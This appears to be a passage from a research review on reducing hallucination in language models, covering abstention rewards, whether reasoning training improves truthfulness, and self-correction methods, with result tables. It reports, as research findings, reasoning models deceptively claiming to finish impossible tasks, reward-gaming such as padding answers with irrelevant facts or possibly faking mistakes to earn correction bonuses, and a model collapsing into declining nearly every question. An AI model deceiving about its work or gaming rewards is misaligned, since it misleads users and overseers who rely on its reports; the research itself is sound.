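With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL cut wrong answers by more than a third and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy. It made about as many errors as the fixed reward of 0.2, but its accuracy was four points higher. This is the best evidence that adjusting the reward to the question helps.

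The advantage is much smaller at more cautious settings. Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it has the highest RA-F1, a score that combines accuracy with the share of given answers that are right. RA-F1 rose from 55.6 to 58.5. If a wrong answer instead subtracts as much as a right answer adds, γ = 1 scores 29.9, the fixed reward of 0.6 scores 29.7, and γ = 0.2 scores 25.0. For a user who strongly wants to avoid errors, a fixed reward seems to do about as well as γ = 1.

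AWA-RL's clearest benefit is stability when the model starts without examples of searching. In that setting, a fixed reward of 0.05 led the model to decline 99.9% of questions, similar to the collapses Gao and colleagues and Che and colleagues describe. With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, the model answered 45.9% correctly and declined 24.6%. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was unreliable. When they made up 30% of the data, the model that started without search examples declined 52.2% of test questions, while the model that started with search examples declined 1.8%.

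These results come from one small model and one encyclopedia, and they measure final answers rather than whether each claim matches its source. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a reward based on past success could teach a model to decline questions about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages more often, because language models tend to know less about them.

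## Does training a model to reason make it more truthful?

A model has to judge what it knows to choose between searching, answering and declining, and it has little chance to do this if it starts its answer immediately. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words, before giving its final answer. Developers teach this mainly through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the result. Reasoning brings in no outside information, so it can correct an error only if the model can work out the right answer from its prompt and its weights, or can tell that it doesn't have one.

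### What reasoning can and cannot supply

The benefit of reasoning is clearest in letter counting. DeepSeek-V3, which received the word DEEPSEEK in chunks, miscounted the Ds, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly. The model could already spell each chunk and only had to write the letters down. A search engine would not have helped, because few web pages list the letters in an arbitrary word, and the model would also receive the text of any such page in chunks.

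Errors in recalled facts are harder to fix by training a model to reason. In Jin and colleagues' fragrance question, the model without search reasoned in the right order, from the perfume to the singer to the birthplace, but named the wrong singer and so gave the wrong city. If a conclusion depends on five recalled facts, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only 59% of the time.

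A chain of thought can also reveal that a model is uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday. A model that generated several dates before answering might detect that none was clearly more likely than the others. Whether it then guesses or admits uncertainty depends on its training. Mathematics problems used for training nearly always have an answer, and "I don't know" usually earns the same reward as a wrong answer, so the model learns to end every chain of thought with an answer.

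Reasoning models also tend to write longer answers. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, about 40% of its answers with ten claims will contain at least one false claim, as will about 64% of those with twenty.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, or safety report, for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Both hallucinated more than the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

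| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: hallucination rate | PersonQA: accuracy | PersonQA: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It said o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more right and wrong ones. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 declined to answer 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 only 8%. o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. Most of o3's extra answers were therefore wrong, but they still raised its score under ordinary grading, which counts only right answers.

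These figures are poor evidence that reasoning makes models hallucinate, because o1 is a reasoning model too. They nevertheless became well known as evidence for that claim. OpenAI itself said that the cause needed more research.

The increase did not continue with gpt-5-thinking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it answered 55% of SimpleQA correctly and 40% incorrectly without web access, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. The faster gpt-5-main answered 46% correctly and 47% incorrectly. In long factual answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing.

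In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations where users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was especially large at very low reasoning settings. Longer reasoning therefore cannot explain all of the improvement.

### Problems without an answer

Commercial models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To isolate it, Shi, Zhao and Song (*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested the models before and after training on problems that had no answer. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know.

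One test problem describes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. One number is erased, the rest average 35 7/17, and the model must find the erased number. In the original version, the list starts at 1, so the answer is 7. The altered version omits this detail, so many answers are possible. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in a set called UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax". But the models were not good at refusing even before training, so they lost only a modest ability.

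Their remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and to reward "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with the mixed version:

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct: ordinary | Qwen: mixed | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: ordinary | Llama: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, UMWP | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Refused, SelfAware (factual) | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
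| Right, GSM8K | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Right, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% | 43% | 40% |
| Right, AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

Accuracy mostly fell only slightly, but it fell more when unanswerable problems made up half of the training data. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed when they made up 10% of the data and needed 30%. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the unanswerable problems and judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes to be correct.

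Shi and colleagues conclude from the SelfAware results that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge outside mathematics. But all the SelfAware questions in the test were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and every answerable question in the study was mathematical. A model that had started refusing factual questions indiscriminately would have scored just as well.

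The reward also does little to train a model to admit ignorance. Suppose the model estimates a probability q that a problem is unanswerable, and a probability p that its own answer is right if the problem is sound. The expected reward is q for "I don't know" and (1 − q)p for answering. When the problem is clearly sound, q is zero, so guessing has the higher expected reward however small p is. Like Abstain-R1's rewards, this teaches a model to spot faulty questions, which is useful but does not stop it from making up an answer to a sound question, such as one about a person's birthday.

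Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of questions in *AbstentionBench*. The benchmark combines 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or outdated answers. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, so a good response asks for it. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for missing details or pointing out the question's flaw counts as abstaining.

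The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 had 24% lower abstention recall, on average, than the ordinary assistants they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. Abstention recall is the share of questions a model declines to answer among those it should decline. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy further but left abstention unchanged on one set of problems and reduced it on another. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

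Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim about reasoning. Both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' chains of thought, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rewards. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, but made it worse when a question lacked necessary context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, reduced abstention.

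The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but do not state this in their answers. However, doubt in a chain of thought is a noisy signal, because when Kirichenko and colleagues counted it as abstention, the models also appeared to abstain more often on questions they should have answered. An instruction describing when to abstain improved the final answers of both kinds of model.

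### More reasoning on the same questions

These experiments show what reasoning training does to a model. They say less about whether a finished model is more truthful when it reasons than when it doesn't. Fan and colleagues tested this on HalluHard, their set of difficult three-turn conversations, by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning versions without web search:

| Hallucination rate, without → with reasoning | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
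|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% → 46.9% | 91.1% → 87.3% | 92.8% → 83.8% | 50.3% → 41.2% | 71.8% → 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% → 33.5% | 79.4% → 75.3% | 72.7% → 74.0% | 36.8% → 32.2% | 58.8% → 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4% → 55.7% | 90.1% → 88.6% | 89.0% → 88.1% | 67.8% → 74.6% | 75.8% → 76.8% |

Reasoning helped both GPT models, but it did nothing for DeepSeek's overall rate. Even for GPT-5.2, legal questions supplied nearly two-thirds of the average improvement. Fan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning only on these questions, so the following results come from the subject in which GPT-5.2 benefited most:

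| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Claims checked | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

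Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from turning reasoning on, rather than from increasing the effort. Its hallucination rate rose again at medium effort, then fell to its lowest point at higher effort. The rise could be chance, because the claims come from only 100 conversations and a conversation with one error tends to contain others.

For Opus 4.5, extra effort produced more claims with about the same proportion of errors. The figures imply that unsupported claims rose from roughly 550 at low effort to 650 at high effort, and supported claims from about 640 to 800. The true increase may be larger, since the judge checked at most five claims per response. A user who wants more material might still prefer the longer answers. GPT-5.2 also made more claims when it reasoned, but its unsupported claims fell from about 590 to 380, so longer answers do not have to contain more errors.

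The effect on abstention also differed between developers. On Fan and colleagues' short questions about obscure and invented things, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it reasoned, while DeepSeek tended to abstain less often. Fan and colleagues suggest that more "effective" thinking makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. This doesn't explain why the models differed, and the researchers could not see how the commercial models had been trained.

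### Rewarding factual reasoning

If mathematics rewards teach the wrong habits for factual questions, a developer could reward factual accuracy instead. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta for long answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They first compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. On average, 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's claims had support, compared with 44.7% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. The figures were 51.4% for Qwen2.5 32B and 38.3% for its reasoning counterpart, QwQ. QwQ gave more supported claims per answer than Qwen2.5, but R1 gave fewer than V3, so a tendency to state more facts cannot explain both results.

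They then trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. First, it wrote ten reasoned answers to each of 3,000 questions, and they fine-tuned it on the most accurate ones. Reinforcement learning on another 4,000 questions followed:

1. The model writes four responses to a question, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. An automatic checker called VeriScore splits the final answer into claims, searches Google for evidence and decides which claims have support.
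3. A language model compares the answer with one from the original Llama and picks the better.
4. GRPO makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

VeriScore originally took about two minutes per response, which is too slow for training. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and reduced this to less than five seconds.

The obvious reward is precision, the share of claims that are supported, but a model can raise it simply by writing less, as it can with FActScore. This happened in the first stage of this training, where selecting the most accurate answers cut the number of supported claims by a quarter.

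Rewarding detail creates another loophole. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The full reward therefore has three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number. B is 1 if the answer beats the original Llama's answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ weight detail and relevance. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. With λ at 0.1, going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds about 0.06, while going from 40 to 50 adds about 0.02. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

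Chen and colleagues tried several weightings. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the answer to the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
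| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision-only reward did not reduce detail here, contrary to the argument about short answers. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason. A single correct claim scores only 1/2, while ten correct claims score 10/11, so very short answers score badly even without a separate reward for detail. The precision-only reward did reduce relevance, and adding the detail reward reduced it further.

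Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model, so its reward gives no separate weight to detail. This model made half as many unsupported claims per answer and 23% more supported ones. Factuality tuning did less well on Llama 2's biographies, where it reduced true claims along with false ones. But the relevance bonus is worth only ten points of precision, so a padded answer can still earn a higher reward if its precision is more than ten points higher. On Factory, the hardest set, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer but the win rate was 47.1%, which suggests that some of the extra facts were irrelevant.

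It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributed. The main comparisons do not include a model trained with the same reward but without a chain of thought, so the reward alone might explain much of the result. The trained model's reasoning relied more on summarising, defining and comparing than on the checking and backtracking common in mathematics. That looks more like planning what to write than testing whether it is true. Automatic graders judged all the results, with no human check.

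*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against the same loopholes by preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training and adding a reward for general quality. It also penalises excessive length, whereas Chen and colleagues' detail term rewards additional correct claims.

### What decides whether reasoning helps

Reasoning helps most when the model's weights already contain the facts needed to work out the answer. It should do little for obscure facts that the weights don't contain, and results at the highest effort settings are consistent with this. On the version of AA-Omniscience in use before October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. Claude Fable 5.1 had 66% accuracy at its second-highest setting and 67% at its highest. Both comparisons are between settings that already use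 a lot of reasoning, so they don't show how much the first few hundred words of reasoning help.

For questions the model cannot answer, the outcome depends on whether training rewarded it for saying so. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as using a broken tool or describing a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. OpenAI then compared it with o3, which also reasons:

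| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses: impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses: broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses: questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The two models differ in other ways, so the new rewards may not account for all of the improvement. But the largest improvements came on tests that closely resembled the training tasks. On AbstentionBench's broader mix of flawed questions, gpt-5-thinking still failed to abstain 47% of the time when it should have.

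## Can a model be trained to correct its own false statements?

A model that has written a false answer may withdraw or replace it before anyone relies on it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model uses only its own knowledge. The model can also revise using outside evidence, such as search results or the output of a program it has run, and only outside evidence can supply a fact the model lacks.

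### When does a second look pay?

Revision can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Suppose that a share p of a model's first answers is right, and that revision fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − p) × f > p × s

If 80% of first answers are right and revision spoils 5% of those, four answers in every hundred go from right to wrong. Only 20 in every hundred were wrong to begin with, so revision must fix more than a fifth of them to gain anything. The condition gets harder to meet as the model gets better:

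| First answers that are right | Share of errors that revision must fix, if it spoils 5% of right answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |

Answering again does not by itself improve accuracy. If a second answer is independent of the first and has the same accuracy p, it will on average correct a share p of the wrong answers and replace a share 1 − p of the right answers with wrong ones. These changes cancel out, because each affects p(1 − p) of all answers. To improve, the model needs some ability to tell which answers are wrong, or something that makes its second attempt more accurate.

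Deleting a doubtful claim, as factuality tuning teaches, is easier than replacing it because the model need not know the truth.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. Nobody told the models whether they had been right. The table gives their accuracy at first, after one review and after two:

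| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | HotpotQA (facts, no documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 75.1% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 38.1% → 41.8% | 26% → 25% → 25% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 79.5% → 80.0% | 49% → 49% → 43% |

Reviewing their own answers never raised the models' accuracy above its starting point. The HotpotQA set had only 100 questions, so the factual results are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the rest. Huang and colleagues attributed GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA to the plausible wrong options in that test, since a request to find problems can push a model towards one of them. The effect also varied with the wording of the request. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was told to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain.

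Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced these to flaws in the experiments. Some had used the answer key to stop the revision as soon as an answer was right, which sets s to zero. With that help, GPT-4's HotpotQA score rose from 49% to 59%. In another study, a model had to write text using a list of concepts, but the first prompt didn't make clear that every concept had to appear. With a clear first prompt, the drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. In a third kind of study, copies of a model debated each other, but the comparison didn't account for the extra computation. On GSM8K, a debate that produced nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

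Newer models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models puzzles and exam questions and asked them to revise their answers without outside help. One task, SAT, asks for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a logical formula. Finding such values is hard, but checking them is easy. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam asks expert-level questions in many subjects. Some of the published results convert into shares of errors fixed and right answers spoiled as follows:

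| Test | Model | Right at first | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 92.7% |
| BBEH, open-ended | DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 47.0% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

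Revision worked very well on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems because the model could test each answer against the formula. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose because few of its initial answers were right. Its scores there are not far from what random guessing might achieve on a multiple-choice test, so part of the gain may come simply from changing answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got more right initially, gained about one point.

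Stav and colleagues also had language models rate how checkable each BBEH task was, and the more checkable tasks tended to show larger gains. However, they did not compare revision with a majority vote, so Huang and colleagues' objection about extra computation remains unanswered.

Noticing an error and fixing it are also separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors but fixed only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%, apparently by solving the problems again from scratch. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, fixed only 17%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, though DeepSeek made just 30 errors, which is weak evidence for this explanation. Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer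 wrong would have had a perfect detection score.

### Training a model to revise

Reinforcement learning can reward successful revision directly. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind did this with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, a model has to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. On its first attempt, it correctly reduces the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gives the remainder as 1. After a standard prompt about a possible error, it works through the product again, simplifying as it goes, and gets the correct remainder, 3.

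They first tried supervised fine-tuning, using two-attempt answers that Gemini 1.5 Flash had written to competition mathematics problems. One version used only attempts that went from wrong to right. Another paired wrong answers with right ones to the same problem. Each also had a variant that added examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave good answers alone. These are the results on 500 test problems, with SCoRe's for comparison:

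| Training | First attempt right | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Second attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 10% | 30% | 41.4% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 12% | 35% | 41.2% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 6% | 4% | 54.0% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 11% | 7% | 54.2% |
| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |
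| SCoRe | 60.0% | 14.5% | 2% | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning failed for two reasons. First, the last fine-tuned version learned never to change its answers, which is a safe way to imitate examples in which most of the text stays the same. Second, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, while the trained model made different ones. During training on paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old errors but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, in coding, a model fine-tuned on paired answers repaired another model's faulty programs almost as well as SCoRe did (59.8% against 60.6%), but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

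Reinforcement learning solves the second problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes. It does not automatically solve the first. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to revise or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and in practice ordinary reinforcement learning led to the latter. SCoRe therefore has two stages:

1. Training rewards only the second attempt, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can improve its score only by changing its answer.
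2. Training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second, equal to α × (r₂ − r₁). Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a fixed multiplier, ideally above 1.

With α at 2, for example, the rewards would be:

| First → second attempt | Reward for the two attempts | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right → right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
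| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

With the bonus, a model earns the lowest reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one. It also appears to earn the highest reward for deliberately making a mistake and then correcting it, if training credits the first attempt with the total reward for both attempts. Che and colleagues had to guard against a similar incentive in their confidence rewards. SCoRe's models show little sign of having exploited the incentive in the bonus, since their first-attempt accuracy in mathematics was 60.0% with or without it. The bonus raised second-attempt accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%, and the first stage of training accounted for three percentage points of that accuracy.

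Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points, because revising went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. This figure overstates the benefit to a user, who could have avoided the original loss by not asking for a revision. A fairer comparison is with a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to answer once, which got 61.8% of problems right. SCoRe's revised answers were 2.6 points more accurate, or 13 more problems out of 500. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and using revisions for half of the solutions increased the gain to 10.5 points.

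The gain was larger in programming. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, the trained model went from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second, while the original model went from 53.7% to 56.7%.

All these gains came in mathematics and code, where software could check every training attempt and the model could solve the problem again from its statement. A later paper, *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), moves the revision into the middle of a solution by training the model, after a wrong step, to prefer a continuation that repairs the step over one that builds on it. This method also relies on reasoning the model can redo, whereas a fact such as a person's birthday can't be worked out this way.

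### Checking facts from memory

A model may nevertheless know a fact that it got wrong in a long answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a request for politicians born in New York. ChatGPT's list included Hillary Clinton, but when asked separately where Clinton was born, it correctly answered Chicago. Their method uses prompts to make a model catch such errors without any further training:

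1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions from memory.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

On list questions like this one, only about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's drafts were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. The biggest test was on biographies. The published scores imply these numbers of true and false claims per biography:

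| Llama 65B | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Each question answered separately | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Answered separately, then compared with the draft | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full method halved the number of false claims and lost only about 5% of the true ones. It works better when the model cannot see its draft, because a model that rereads its own false statement tends to repeat it. The same thing happened across turns in HalluHard's conversations. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, which the model tended to answer with yes whether or not the fact was right.

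In biographies and lists, the method worked mainly by deleting material. On the lists, the best version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones. On a set of factual questions with several answers each, the method also helped the model find more of the correct answers, raising the share it found from 38% to 46%.

In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) tried to train two small models, Phi3-mini and Qwen2.5 1.5B, to correct their own wrong answers. They used 500 questions from Natural Questions. In each of ten rounds, a model answered questions and wrote several corrections to each answer. It was then trained only on the corrections that turned a wrong answer into a right one, according to the answer key.

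When Phi3-mini corrected the untrained model's first answers, accuracy rose from 29.4% to as much as 37.4%. This gain is not clear evidence of self-correction, because training on corrections alone also improved the model's own first answers. When the model wrote both after each round of training, its first answers reached 39.2% at best and its corrections 39.4%, a difference of one question in 500. Qwen's corrections were never more accurate than its first answers.

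The training evidently helped Phi3-mini answer factual questions, but most of the improvement appeared on the first attempt, which makes the revision step redundant. Even these figures may overstate the method's benefit. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report whichever of the ten rounds scored best on the test questions, and they count an answer as right if it contains the correct one, so an answer that mentions several possibilities is more likely to be counted as right.

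### Facts the model never learned

A model that has never seen Adam Kalai's birthday cannot work it out through further reasoning. If its first guess was wrong, 364 dates remain and it has no basis for choosing among them, so a second guess will be right about 0.3% of the time. Kalai and colleagues' argument about arbitrary facts applies to checking answers as well as producing them. Without outside evidence, the model can at best detect that it is guessing and withdraw the claim.

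A model may not even detect its own false statements. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification can confirm a wrong answer if it draws only on the model's own knowledge, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Llama 65B with Chain-of-Verification wrote more accurate biographies than PerplexityAI, which uses search, but PerplexityAI remained better on very rare facts.

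Adding search to the checking step is the obvious remedy, but Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, found that it depends heavily on what the search returns. They took 819 news summaries containing deliberate errors and had GPT-4o mini correct them with two prompting methods, Chain-of-Verification and RARR, which shows the model examples of small, careful edits. A language model scored the factuality of the results out of 100. A second model estimated the probability that each corrected summary contradicted the one a person had written:

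| Evidence | RARR: factuality | RARR: contradiction | Chain-of-Verification: factuality | Chain-of-Verification: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 62 | 40% | 45 | 42% |
| Google snippets | 56 | 32% | 50 | 34% |
| Bing snippets | 60 | 35% | 46 | 35% |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 49 | 40% | 42 | 41% |
| The original article | 67 | 19% | 63 | 18% |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that correcting facts effectively requires external search, though their own figures are less clear. Google and Bing reduced contradictions, but every search engine lowered RARR's factuality score. Only the original article improved every measure, and it cut contradictions by more than half.

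Memory may have done fairly well because many of the inserted errors were easy to spot. One summary said that a telescope helped "biologists" look into the distant universe, and another described a company as "triumphant" and "thriving" although police had arrested its founder on fraud charges. A model can fix these errors with common sense. Revision also introduced new problems. Chain-of-Verification revised the second summary to say that the company's chief executive had been arrested on fraud charges and then that there was no information about the arrest.

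*SERC* (2026) tries to make better use of the evidence by borrowing methods that engineers use to correct errors in transmitted data, and it needs no training. An 8-billion-parameter model using SERC and retrieved documents reached higher factual precision than a 14-billion-parameter model using Chain-of-Verification and retrieval. This suggests that a good checking procedure can make up for some difference in size, though precision does not measure how many true claims remain after correction.

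A model can also be trained specifically to correct false claims. *CECOR* (2026) first fine-tunes a model to rewrite artificially corrupted claims, then applies reinforcement learning to naturally occurring false claims. The reward is the sum of scores for agreement with the evidence, similarity to the original claim and fluency. Without the similarity term, the model could replace a false claim with any true statement in the evidence, much as Chen and colleagues' early model padded an answer with true but irrelevant facts. But this term also discourages the large changes that a badly mistaken claim might need.

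A model that revises with documents must first judge which ones are relevant, and it can get that wrong too. Self-RAG's markers rate each passage on its own. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering Through Backtracking Correction*, instead train a model to assess several documents in turn and to correct its own mistaken assessments. With three documents, training starts at the last one:

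1. The model receives correct assessments of the first two documents, then judges the third and answers the question.
2. If it misjudges the third, it sees the correct label and rewrites its reasoning.
3. Training makes the corrected reasoning more probable than the original mistake.
4. The process moves back to the second document, then to the first, so the model has to get more and more of the chain right by itself.

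Feng and colleagues report that this made models better at ignoring irrelevant documents. As in SCoRe, the correct labels are needed only in training. The model is correcting something it can check by reading, and in this respect having evidence makes a factual question more like a mathematics problem.

### Self-correction learned in pre-training

People usually delete their mistakes before publishing, so ordinary training text seldom shows a wrong step followed by its correction. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), Allen-Zhu, Li, Ye and Xu tested the effect of training on text that does. They generated mathematics problems in which each quantity depends on others, and the usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. They inserted mistakes of this kind into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then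 the correct step.

Researchers pre-trained some models from scratch on solutions containing false starts and others on error-free solutions, using the same amount of text. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy was 78% with error-free text and about 94% when each step had a one in two chance of a false start. Because the mistakes took up part of the text, the second model saw fewer problems, but it still did better.

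At moderate error rates, the model seldom made mistakes like those in its training text, even when the training loss included them. With a one-in-five chance of a false start in the training text, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. This is because mistakes vary more than correct steps do. Suppose that two correct steps and eight wrong ones are possible, and half of the training examples choose a wrong one. Each correct step then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one only about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable step will still pick a correct one.

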